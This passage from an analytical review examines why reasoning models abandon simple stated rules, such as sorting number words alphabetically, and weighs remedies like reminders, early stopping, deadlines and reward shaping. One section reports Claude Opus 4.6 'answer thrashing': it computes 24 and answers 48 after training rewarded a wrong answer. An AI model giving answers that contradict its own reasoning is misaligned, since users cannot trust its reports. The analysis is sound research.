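Here *a*ⱼ is the attention to token *j*, averaged over the heads, and the sum covers every token in *C*. The researchers averaged α over the tokens of the final answer to get a value β for each layer, once for a direct answer and once for an answer after reasoning. The drop is the difference:

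Δβ = β(direct) − β(after reasoning)

In most cases, the model paid less attention to the constraints after reasoning (a positive Δβ). The drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had made the answer worse, especially in the early and middle layers. Where reasoning had helped, attention to the constraints often rose during the answer.

Part of the drop occurs because the attention weights always add up to 1, so the average weight per token shrinks as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, each token would get a weight of 0.01. After 400 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.002, even though the model would still be treating every token alike. The formula doesn't correct for the added length.

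Trace length probably doesn't explain why the drop was larger where reasoning did harm. In the two models whose attention Li and colleagues plotted, the length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with its effect on the score (between −0.004 and 0.09). This also fits poorly with the idea that a rule weakens with distance from the prompt, since longer traces should then have done more harm. The "Wait" experiment by Fu and colleagues fits that idea better, because their small model followed fewer rules as they extended its reasoning.

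Attention weights are weak evidence of cause. A large weight shows that the model drew on a token, but not what information it took or whether that information affected the answer. A small weight may not matter if the same information is available elsewhere. In the number-word runs, DeepSeek-r1 had restated the rule in its trace, so it could have drawn on the restatement instead of the prompt. Constraint attention would then fall even if the model were still fully using the rule.

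Li and colleagues also measured attention without changing it, so they can't show that low attention caused the models to break rules. Their plots come from models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, which were prompted to reason. A rule can also remain accessible to a model that has stopped following it. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests, Gemma could still report that two instructions conflicted when it no longer obeyed the one with priority.

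For number words, this explanation predicts more errors when more text separates the rule from the final list, and fewer when the rule is repeated just before the list. It doesn't explain why the model would choose numeric order, which also requires the competition between value and spelling. It better fits some of DeepSeek-r1's other failures, such as runs where the model compared letters at length and then explained sorting in general terms instead of returning a list.

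### A first guess that keeps coming back

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, suggest almost the opposite, that the prompt can have too much influence late in the trace. In their account, a model guesses an answer as soon as it reads a question, and if its reasoning then leads to a different answer, the conflict triggers more checking. In their example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". Its first guess was two, and it kept checking even after it had correctly counted three.

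The researchers measured the guess by ending the model's reasoning before it began, which forced an immediate answer. They did this 64 times per question with varied wording, then compared the guesses with the answer the model gave after reasoning normally. For numerical questions, the "deviation" is the average difference between the guesses and that answer. If the reasoned answer for "strawberry" were three, and half the guesses were two and half were three, the deviation would be 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the deviation is the share of guesses that disagree with the reasoned answer.

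The experiments tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on letter counting, logic questions and AIME problems. Each main comparison split the questions into a low-deviation half and a high-deviation half. Responses in the high-deviation half were 21% to 43% longer.

Harder questions could cause both worse guesses and longer traces. Dang and colleagues reply that the models used about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer regardless of the deviation, so the extra length came after that answer. This argument is reasonable but indirect. Their two interventions on the distilled model provide better evidence.

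In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer in its trace, then let it continue. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers and how much the deletion reduced the reasoning after that first answer. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | Reduction in later reasoning | Accuracy with question kept | Accuracy with question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
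| Letter counting, English | 31.1 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 35.8 | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| Logic | 33.1 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 46.7 |

The gain on the 2025 AIME is three problems out of 30, so the reduction in length is the more reliable result. But deleting the question removes both a reminder of the guess and the text the model would need to check its work, and the model may stop early because it can't check. The experiment therefore shows that access to the question prolongs reasoning, but not that a wrong guess does.

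The other intervention changed the guess itself. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 paraphrases of an answer to each letter-counting question, then tested it on the same questions. As a control, they trained it on statements about other questions.

When the model was taught wrong answers to questions with low deviation, its responses averaged 454.9 tokens and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 355.5 tokens and 89.5% in the control. When it was taught right answers to questions with high deviation, its responses averaged 412.1 tokens and its accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 600.8 tokens and 67.0%.

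This is good causal evidence because the researchers changed the answer the model was inclined to give and kept the questions the same. It also shows that a wrong inclination can reduce accuracy as well as waste tokens. However, accuracy may have fallen because the model learned the wrong count from 50 statements of it, rather than because of extra checking.

Dang and colleagues also measured attention, and they did correct for the length of the text. When the model was about to recheck its work, attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level. This is compatible with the drop that Li and colleagues found, because they measured attention during the final answer rather than at moments of doubt within a trace. Together, the two results suggest that a prompt's influence may rise and fall during a run, although attention is no better evidence of cause here than in the study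 by Li and colleagues. A SortBench prompt contains both the sorting instruction and the number words, so renewed attention to the prompt could strengthen the influence of either one.

If a wrong first guess causes the number-word errors, DeepSeek-r1 should return numeric order when forced to answer immediately, at least on the lists it later gets wrong. It should also recheck more on lists where numeric and alphabetical order differ greatly. No published study has tested either prediction. There is some reason to doubt that the first guess would be numeric, because the SortBench models without long reasoning did not convert the words to numbers. An immediate answer from DeepSeek-r1 might be alphabetical too, and the first guess would then favor the correct order. In ReasoningTrap, the two Qwen3 models were also more accurate with thinking off, so their wrong answers may not have started as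 quick guesses.

The account also doesn't explain why a model would give its guess instead of the answer it reasoned out. The full DeepSeek-R1 got 99.2% of the Chinese letter-counting questions right after reasoning, although its most common guess was right on only 55.8%. In nearly all these runs, the conflict used extra tokens but didn't lead to a wrong answer. In their survey of how reasoning models work, Hu and colleagues report that a model's internal activity can indicate that an answer is correct, but the model often fails to use this signal to stop. That would explain why a model keeps checking, but not why it ends up with a wrong answer.

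### Habits learned from hard problems

Developers train reasoning models largely on difficult problems and reward them for correct final answers. Looking for a hidden pattern, trying another approach or questioning the first result often helps with such problems. A model may then do the same with an easy prompt that resembles a hard one.

DeepSeek-r1's search for an equation behind a list of integers looks like this kind of habit. It would be a sensible way to start a number-sequence puzzle, but it doesn't help to sort a list. The familiar puzzles in ReasoningTrap and the paradoxes in Gema and colleagues' tests also led models to use elaborate methods that the questions didn't need. Hu and colleagues describe research in which the length of a trace often depended on how similar a problem was to the training data, not on how much computation it required. In other work they cover, some models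 kept reasoning even when the prompt told them to answer directly or gave them the correct answer.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, argue that training leaves models poor at matching their effort to the question. They propose that an ideal model would reason in proportion to a question's complexity:

*C*(*x*) ≈ α × κ(*x*)

*C*(*x*) is the average number of reasoning tokens for question *x*, κ(*x*) is the smallest number of elementary steps that would solve it, and α is a constant for each model. Since κ is usually impractical to calculate, the researchers tested two consequences. A model should reason at least as long on a more complex question as on a simpler one. And when a prompt combines two unrelated questions, the model should use about as many tokens as it would in total if asked them separately.

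In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a squaring question but only 817 on a question that asked for a sum and then a square. It was also less accurate on the simpler question, at 38% against 50%. The paper's main tests used eight responses per question. If the opening example did too, those percentages would fit three and four correct answers, so a single response may account for the difference in accuracy.

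In the larger tests, most of the 11 models reasoned longer as questions required more steps, so the results don't support the idea that models generally reason longest about the easiest questions. The researchers wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and programming, each in 30 versions with increasing numbers of steps, and tested models that included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 2026. One exception to the trend was a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, whose traces tended to get shorter on the language questions as steps were added. The models did much worse on combined questions, where the trace should have been as long as the traces for the separate questions put together but was not.

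Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training methods that rarely specify how much reasoning a problem should get. They found that further training could make the reasoning lengths add up better and also improve accuracy, so training affects how models distribute their reasoning. But the paper doesn't show that the original training caused the mismatch, or examine whether poorly distributed reasoning leads models to break rules.

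If this explanation is right, the distilled DeepSeek-r1 in SortBench acquired these habits by imitating R1. Llama 3.1 70B, its closest counterpart without that training, did not convert number words, which fits this explanation. A stronger test would train copies of one base model on different material. If a model began to order number words by value after training on mathematics, but stopped when the training also included many easy string tasks, the training would be responsible.

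Without such a test, this explanation can fit almost any result. OpenAI also trained o3-mini to reason, and it sorted every short list of number words correctly. Models favored familiar orders even before reasoning training existed. GPT-4, for example, sorted words much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Ordinary text is full of number words in counting order, so a model could learn to favor that order without being rewarded for solving math problems.

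### Computing one answer and giving another

Training can also leave a model with a specific wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 and then answered 48, an example of what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", in which a model alternates between two answers. The model wrote in its trace, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its final response still derived 24 in one sentence and gave the area as 48 in the next.

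Anthropic often saw this on problems where, as here, training had rewarded a wrong answer. It used an attribution graph, which maps how parts of a model's internal activity contribute to its output, to trace the "48" to a "say 48" feature already active in the problem statement. An activation oracle, which describes a model's internal activity in words, gave descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48" for a token in that statement.

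This connects the training and first-guess explanations. The mistaken reward taught the model to answer 48, and the model returned to that answer when it read the problem and kept it despite calculating correctly. Dang and colleagues did something similar on purpose when they fine-tuned a model on wrong letter counts, and its responses became longer and less accurate.

DeepSeek-r1's case is different because Herbold generated the lists for the benchmark, so the model is unlikely to have memorized wrong answers to them. It could have learned a general preference for counting order, but no one has shown that such a preference can override a stated rule as strongly as a memorized answer can. The evidence from Opus 4.6 is also narrow, because Anthropic reports tracing the wrong answer to the problem statement in only one transcript. In other cases of answer thrashing, it found active features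 related to panic, frustration or admitting errors, but these don't show where the wrong answers came from. Anthropic saw no such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use and expects it to be rare outside training. It had seen similar behavior in Opus 4.5, and its system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on answer thrashing.

The triangle case may show that a model's written reasoning doesn't always control its answer. Hu and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models reached correct answers after invalid reasoning, and in which training on corrupted traces did little harm. DeepSeek-r1 might therefore have written the alphabetical rule only because traces usually start by describing the task, and never used it to sort. If so, it didn't drop the rule. But Herbold found that when the reasoning ended after the correct description, the model did the task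 as intended, which suggests that the rule usually had some effect.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true together. The words' values could supply the wrong order, training could make the model favor that order and recheck its work often, and each recheck could give the wrong order another chance to replace the rule. The main conflict is over the prompt's role. If the instruction fades, the prompt has too little influence by the time the model writes its list, whereas if a first guess persists, the model keeps returning to the prompt, which revives the guess each time.

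The most useful test would be to take lists that DeepSeek-r1 usually puts in numeric order and make it answer before it reasons, as Dang and colleagues did with letter counting. Numeric answers would support the first-guess explanation. Alphabetical answers would mean that the wrong order appears during the reasoning. That would be strong evidence against the first-guess explanation and would leave a fading instruction or a habit learned in training as better explanations.

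Repeating the full prompt just before the final list would be another way to test the two explanations. If the instruction has faded, the model should produce more alphabetical lists. Repeating the prompt should not weaken a persistent guess, though, and the model might start checking again. Repeating only the sorting rule, without the number words, would then show whether the rule or the words made the difference. Researchers could run both experiments on the 70B model from SortBench, because it is open.

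## What reduces the failure, and at what cost

Repeating a rule just before the answer was a partial remedy on MathIF, Fu and colleagues' set of mathematics problems with format rules attached. The models followed more rules but solved fewer problems, and several other remedies involve a similar trade-off. Repeating the rule could also help test the explanations for the number-word errors.

### Reminders and hints

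When a model had nearly finished reasoning, Fu and colleagues inserted the word "Wait" and then repeated the original rules. Across the 420 prompts, this reminder raised the share on which Qwen3-32B followed every rule from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its mathematics accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%.

The tradeoff was worse for smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 followed every rule on 19 more prompts but gave 39 more wrong answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B dropped from 218 right answers to 126, while the average share of rules it followed rose by less than a percentage point.

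Fu and colleagues think the reminder works by shortening the distance between the rule and the answer, which fits the idea that instructions lose influence as the reasoning gets longer. But the word "Wait" may have led the models to abandon some right answers. When Fu and colleagues inserted "Wait" without a reminder, the small R1 model followed fewer rules, so the reminder probably produced the gain. A reminder without "Wait" might lose fewer right answers.

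Jang and colleagues tried a different kind of prompt on Qwen3-32B, adding a statement that the problem contained no typographical errors and that the model had to follow the instructions. They wrote three versions of this hint, based on the three patterns they had found in contaminated traces. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the altered problems in ReasoningTrap and on the originals.

| Hint | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
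|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| First | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| Third | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |

The first hint raised accuracy on the two sets of altered problems by 13 and 10 points without lowering it on the originals. Each altered score has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it appears in both sets. Forcing the model to answer after 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems more than the hint did, but it cut accuracy on the originals to 28.7%.

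With the hint, the model still got more than half of the altered problems wrong, although faulty answer keys account for some of those errors. The hint also tells the model that the prompt has no mistakes, which the person adding it may not know. On the flawed problems that Ma and colleagues wrote, such as Zaid's impossible budget, the hint would be false and might stop a model from pointing out the flaw.

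### Worked examples and second looks

Li and colleagues tested four remedies on models prompted to reason before answering. The table gives IFEval scores in percent for six of these models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | With worked examples | With a second look | Model decides whether to reason | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
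| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |

Li and colleagues corrected the reasoning and answers in typical failures by hand, then put four of these worked examples in each IFEval prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 8 points, but all four Llama models and Mixtral lost between 22 and 33 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the prompts had room for too few examples, and that examples taken from certain models' outputs may have introduced bias. Neither reason explains very well why Llama 3.1 70B did so much worse than it had with no examples. On ComplexBench, where prompts had three examples, the same model improved from 60.2%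 to 66.8%.

In the second-look method, which Li and colleagues call self-reflection, the model reasons and answers, then reviews both in a separate run and keeps or revises the answer. All six models in the table scored higher with this method than with reasoning alone, and four scored higher than when they answered directly.

Additional reasoning therefore repaired some of the damage from the initial reasoning. One likely reason is that a model can check a finished text for commas, but can't check one it is still planning. Li and colleagues tested this review only on answers that followed reasoning, so the results don't show whether reviewing a direct answer would have worked even better.

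The second look requires another full run, and it made most of the models worse on ComplexBench, where DeepSeek-V3 fell from 71.1% to 65.2%. The smallest models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, also got worse on IFEval, perhaps because they judged their own work poorly.

### Deciding when to reason

The last two columns of the table show what happened when reasoning became optional. In one version, the model read the instruction and decided whether to reason. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3 8B scored exactly the same as when they always reasoned, which suggests they almost always chose to reason. Li and colleagues found that the models usually recognized when reasoning would help but also chose it in many cases where it wouldn't.

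In the other version, a separate classifier decided whether the model should reason. Li and colleagues compared each model's direct and reasoned answers on half of the prompts, trained the classifier to predict where reasoning would do better, and used it on the other half. It raised Llama 3 8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%, the largest gain of the four remedies for that model.

Llama 3 8B scored 75.2% when it never reasoned, so switching reasoning off would have been simpler and better than using a classifier to decide when to reason. The same is true of 10 of the 13 models in the full IFEval results, although the scores without reasoning cover all the prompts and the classifier scores cover only half. A perfect classifier would beat both always reasoning and never reasoning, because reasoning helps on some prompts. These classifiers were right about 75% to 92% of the time in validation, and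 each model needs its own.

A classifier makes more sense for a system that handles both mathematics and formatting, because turning reasoning off altogether would hurt its mathematics. With the classifier, Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.8% on ComplexBench, a point above its score without reasoning.

### Why stopping early doesn't save the right answer

Early stopping lets a model reason but ends the trace sooner. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. The figures are percentages, except for the number of steps.

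| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Stopping a model once its forced answers agree removes waste, because a model that keeps confirming an answer gives the same forced answer every time. It does not prevent harm, because a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. Suppose a model sorting number words is stopped as soon as two forced answers in a row agree. If both are the correct alphabetical list, the rule prevents further reasoning from changing it. But the model may give the numerical list twice before it works out that the items are strings, and the rule then makes that wrong list the final answer.

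The reported rise in harmful overthinking is doubtful, because shortening a trace can remove correct prefixes but can't add any. Without early stopping, 76.6% of runs contained a correct prefix (66.5% ended correctly, and 10.1% reached the right answer but lost it). With the five-step rule, the total is 82.7%, which is impossible if both rows describe the same traces scored the same way. It is safer to conclude that early stopping greatly reduced the amount of reasoning and lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

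Caldarella and colleagues also compared VL-Rethinker with DualMind-VLM, a model trained to choose whether to reason. DualMind-VLM's traces were about half as long, and it lost fewer right answers, with a harmful overthinking rate of 8.6% against 11.1%. But it also found fewer right answers, so it was no more accurate, at 66.3% against 66.6%.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* sets out what a good stopping rule would have to estimate. Let π be the probability that the model's answer is right if it stops now, and Φ the probability that its final answer is right if it continues. Then

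expected gain in accuracy from stopping = π − Φ

Some methods train a program to predict whether a run will end correctly. This estimates only Φ, the chance of a correct answer if the run continues to its end, and not π, the chance if it stops now. Two runs can both have a Φ of 50% while π is 75% in one and 25% in the other. Stopping would help the first run and hurt the second, but the program would make the same prediction for both.

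Looking only at the current answer is no better. Researchers took 90 points in the reasoning of a small distilled version of R1 where it had the right answer, and inserted a sentence claiming there was an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning.

On these competition mathematics problems, even a perfect stopping rule, with access to the correct answers, would have raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one, while saving 39% of the tokens. Of the 44 practical settings that the researchers tried on the smaller model, every one that saved tokens lowered accuracy, by between 0.9 and 45.5 percentage points.

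The models rarely lost a right answer, so there was little to gain. The researchers restarted the smaller model four times from each of 379 points where it had the right answer, and it kept that answer in all four runs from 348 of them. Qwen3.5-2B, a 2026 model, lost an early right answer in 1.9% of its runs.

Early stopping can help more when a prompt contains a misleading cue, as Qwen3-32B's results on the altered AIME problems show. But taking advantage of this requires knowing in advance that a problem is easier than it looks.

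### Deadlines and effort settings

Pu and colleagues developed THOUGHTTERMINATOR to limit a model's reasoning to what each question needs. A language model predicts the question's difficulty, and the method converts that prediction into a token deadline based on the shortest successful answers to similar questions. While the reasoning model works, the method inserts a message at least every 250 tokens showing how many tokens the model has used and how many remain. It ends the run as soon as a final answer appears in the required format, and if none has appeared by the deadline, it forces the model to give one.

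This cut the two measures of wasted tokens by 76% to 98%. Its effect on accuracy varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy without deadlines | Accuracy with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 94% | 80% |
| R1 distilled, 8B | 92% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 80% | 79% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 73% | 81% |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 50% | 80% |

The deadlines greatly helped the weakest model and took away most of the strongest model's advantage. All five models ended up within two points of each other, which is odd given how much their abilities differ. The deadlines or the way the method extracts answers may have affected the scores more than the models' abilities did. A user of QwQ-32B would lose 14 points of accuracy in exchange for shorter answers.

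Many reasoning models instead offer an effort setting, which lets users request more or less reasoning without fixing a stopping point. Lowering the effort does not reliably prevent overriding. When Jang and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini on the altered MATH500 problems, its accuracy was 26.5% at low effort, 37.5% at medium and 38.5% at high. Accuracy was lower with less effort, perhaps because some altered problems still require substantial reasoning, whereas it rose when they cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short.

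On the altered AIME problems, o4-mini scored 19.1% at low effort and 25.0% at medium. The high-effort score, 22.8%, is doubtful because all three figures reported for that setting match o3-mini's in the paper's main results. For mathematics, the main results use o4-mini's low-effort scores, so they understate what the model could do.

For 2026 models, the published results on effort, such as those for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, mostly concern difficult questions. Developers don't appear to have published tests of whether late-2026 models' effort settings, or their own decisions about how long to think, stop them from abandoning a simple rule. Average accuracy isn't enough to measure this, because a setting can correct some answers and ruin others without changing the average. A useful test would count the answers corrected and the answers ruined on tasks as easy as sorting four words.

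### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer however the model reached it. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025) added rewards for the reasoning itself and used them to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Before training, the model scored 68.6% without reasoning and 65.2% with it on a test of 1,000 questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds.

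The new reward was

*R* = 5 × *R*(correct) + *R*(format) + *R*(consistency) + *R*(keywords) + *R*(length)

The length reward is 1 − *n*/256, where *n* is the number of reasoning tokens. A 64-token trace earns 0.75 and a 192-token trace earns 0.25. This difference is only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, so there is little incentive to sacrifice accuracy for brevity. The keyword reward encourages terms from audio analysis and phrases typical of structured argument.

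Ke-Omni-R, an audio model trained with rewards only for correctness and format, counted three telephone rings in its reasoning and then answered two. Fan and colleagues' consistency reward is meant to prevent such errors. It measures how many words the reasoning shares with the answer and with the question.

After training, the model scored 77.1% with reasoning and 73.7% without, so reasoning, which had been harmful, now helped. Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, represented in the comparison by Ke-Omni-R, which already scored 74.6% with reasoning. Adding the consistency reward raised the score to 75.2%, keywords to 76.2%, reworded training questions to 76.5% and the length reward to 77.1%. The last step is a gain of six questions out of 1,000, which could be chance, and accuracy on speech fell from 77.5% to 74.8%.

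This consistency reward would not fix the number-word errors, because the alphabetical and numerical lists contain the same words and so have the same word overlap with any trace. The traces produced with this reward were also far shorter than those of most text models, and results were best at about 35 to 40 tokens.

DASH, a method for text models described in *Know When to Stop*, more directly targets cases where a model finds the right answer and then loses it. Standard training gives every token in a response the same advantage, so in these cases it discourages the steps that found the answer along with the steps that lost it. DASH divides the trace at each answer the model writes down. It rewards a stretch that leads to a right answer and penalizes one that leads to a wrong answer, with a heavier penalty on later tokens in that stretch. The reward shrinks each time the model confirms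 the same right answer again.

In the number-word case, DASH would reward the steps that produced the alphabetical list and penalize the later steps that changed it to numerical order. So far, it has shown modest gains in mathematics. For a 4-billion-parameter model, adding DASH to the better of two standard training methods raised average accuracy on four tests from 58.1% to 59.5%. Accuracy rose on three but fell from 50.3% to 47.5% on the 2025 AIME. With the other standard method, DASH added 1.5 and 4.1 points in two larger models.

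Rewarding short correct answers worked less well. It left the 4-billion-parameter model's average almost unchanged, at 56.9% compared with 57.0%, and lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 61.8% to 58.5%. Penalizing the steps that lose an answer seems more useful than penalizing length in general.

Other methods aim at instruction following. Fu and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained only for correct mathematics, the share of MathIF prompts on which it followed every rule fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Adding a small reward for using the markers around its reasoning raised this to 14.5% but lowered average mathematics accuracy from 28.4% to 24.8%. The extra reward did little for models already specialized in mathematics. *ImpRIF* (2026) rewards the quality of the reasoning, which improved instruction following in both model sizes tested, especially on tasks that require more logic,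 such as those in ComplexBench.

Merging two models can also restore instruction following without further training. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model built from the same base model. They subtracted the base model's parameters from those of the instruction-tuned model and added an adjusted version of the difference to the reasoning model.

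A crude merge can damage the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the reasoning spills into the answer and may break a length limit. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues removed the part of the difference that would affect these markers, then gave more weight to the parts that increased attention to instructions. They report substantially better results on four instruction-following tests, while performance held up on nine tests of reasoning and general ability. The method needs access to a model's parameters, so only developers can use it on closed models.

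### Running code to sort the list

A model that can run Python does not have to compare words letter by letter. It still has to write the right program. Here are three that it might write for the same four words, where `value` is a function that converts a number word to a number:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| `sorted(["three", "ten", "one", "two"])` | "one", "ten", "three", "two" |
| `sorted([3, 10, 1, 2])` | 1, 2, 3, 10 |
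| `sorted(["three", "ten", "one", "two"], key=value)` | "one", "two", "three", "ten" |

Python carries out all three correctly, but only the first follows the SortBench prompt. In the second, the model has already replaced the strings with numbers. In the third, it passes the words to Python but tells it to sort them by value. If a model drops the alphabetical rule before it writes the program, running the program just produces the wrong list more reliably.

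Code would help with other SortBench failures, provided the model copies the list into the program accurately or reads it from a file. Python doesn't lose items or compare letters incorrectly, which should matter most for lists of 128 or 256 words. If o3-mini converted long lists to integers because comparing letters was laborious, a code tool would also remove its reason to do so. No one seems to have published a test of number-word sorting with a code tool.

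A program can also check the result. Comparing the items in the output with those in the input would catch the integers in the second row but not the reordered words in the third. Catching the reordered words requires a check that applies the alphabetical rule, and a user who can write that check can sort the list without the model.

Checks are more useful for format rules, which are often easy to test but hard to satisfy while writing. A one-line program would have found 69 uses of the letter "i" in Qwen3-4B's scoring guide, where the model had put the number at five. The model could then have revised the guide, but this would have required another run and might have introduced other errors.
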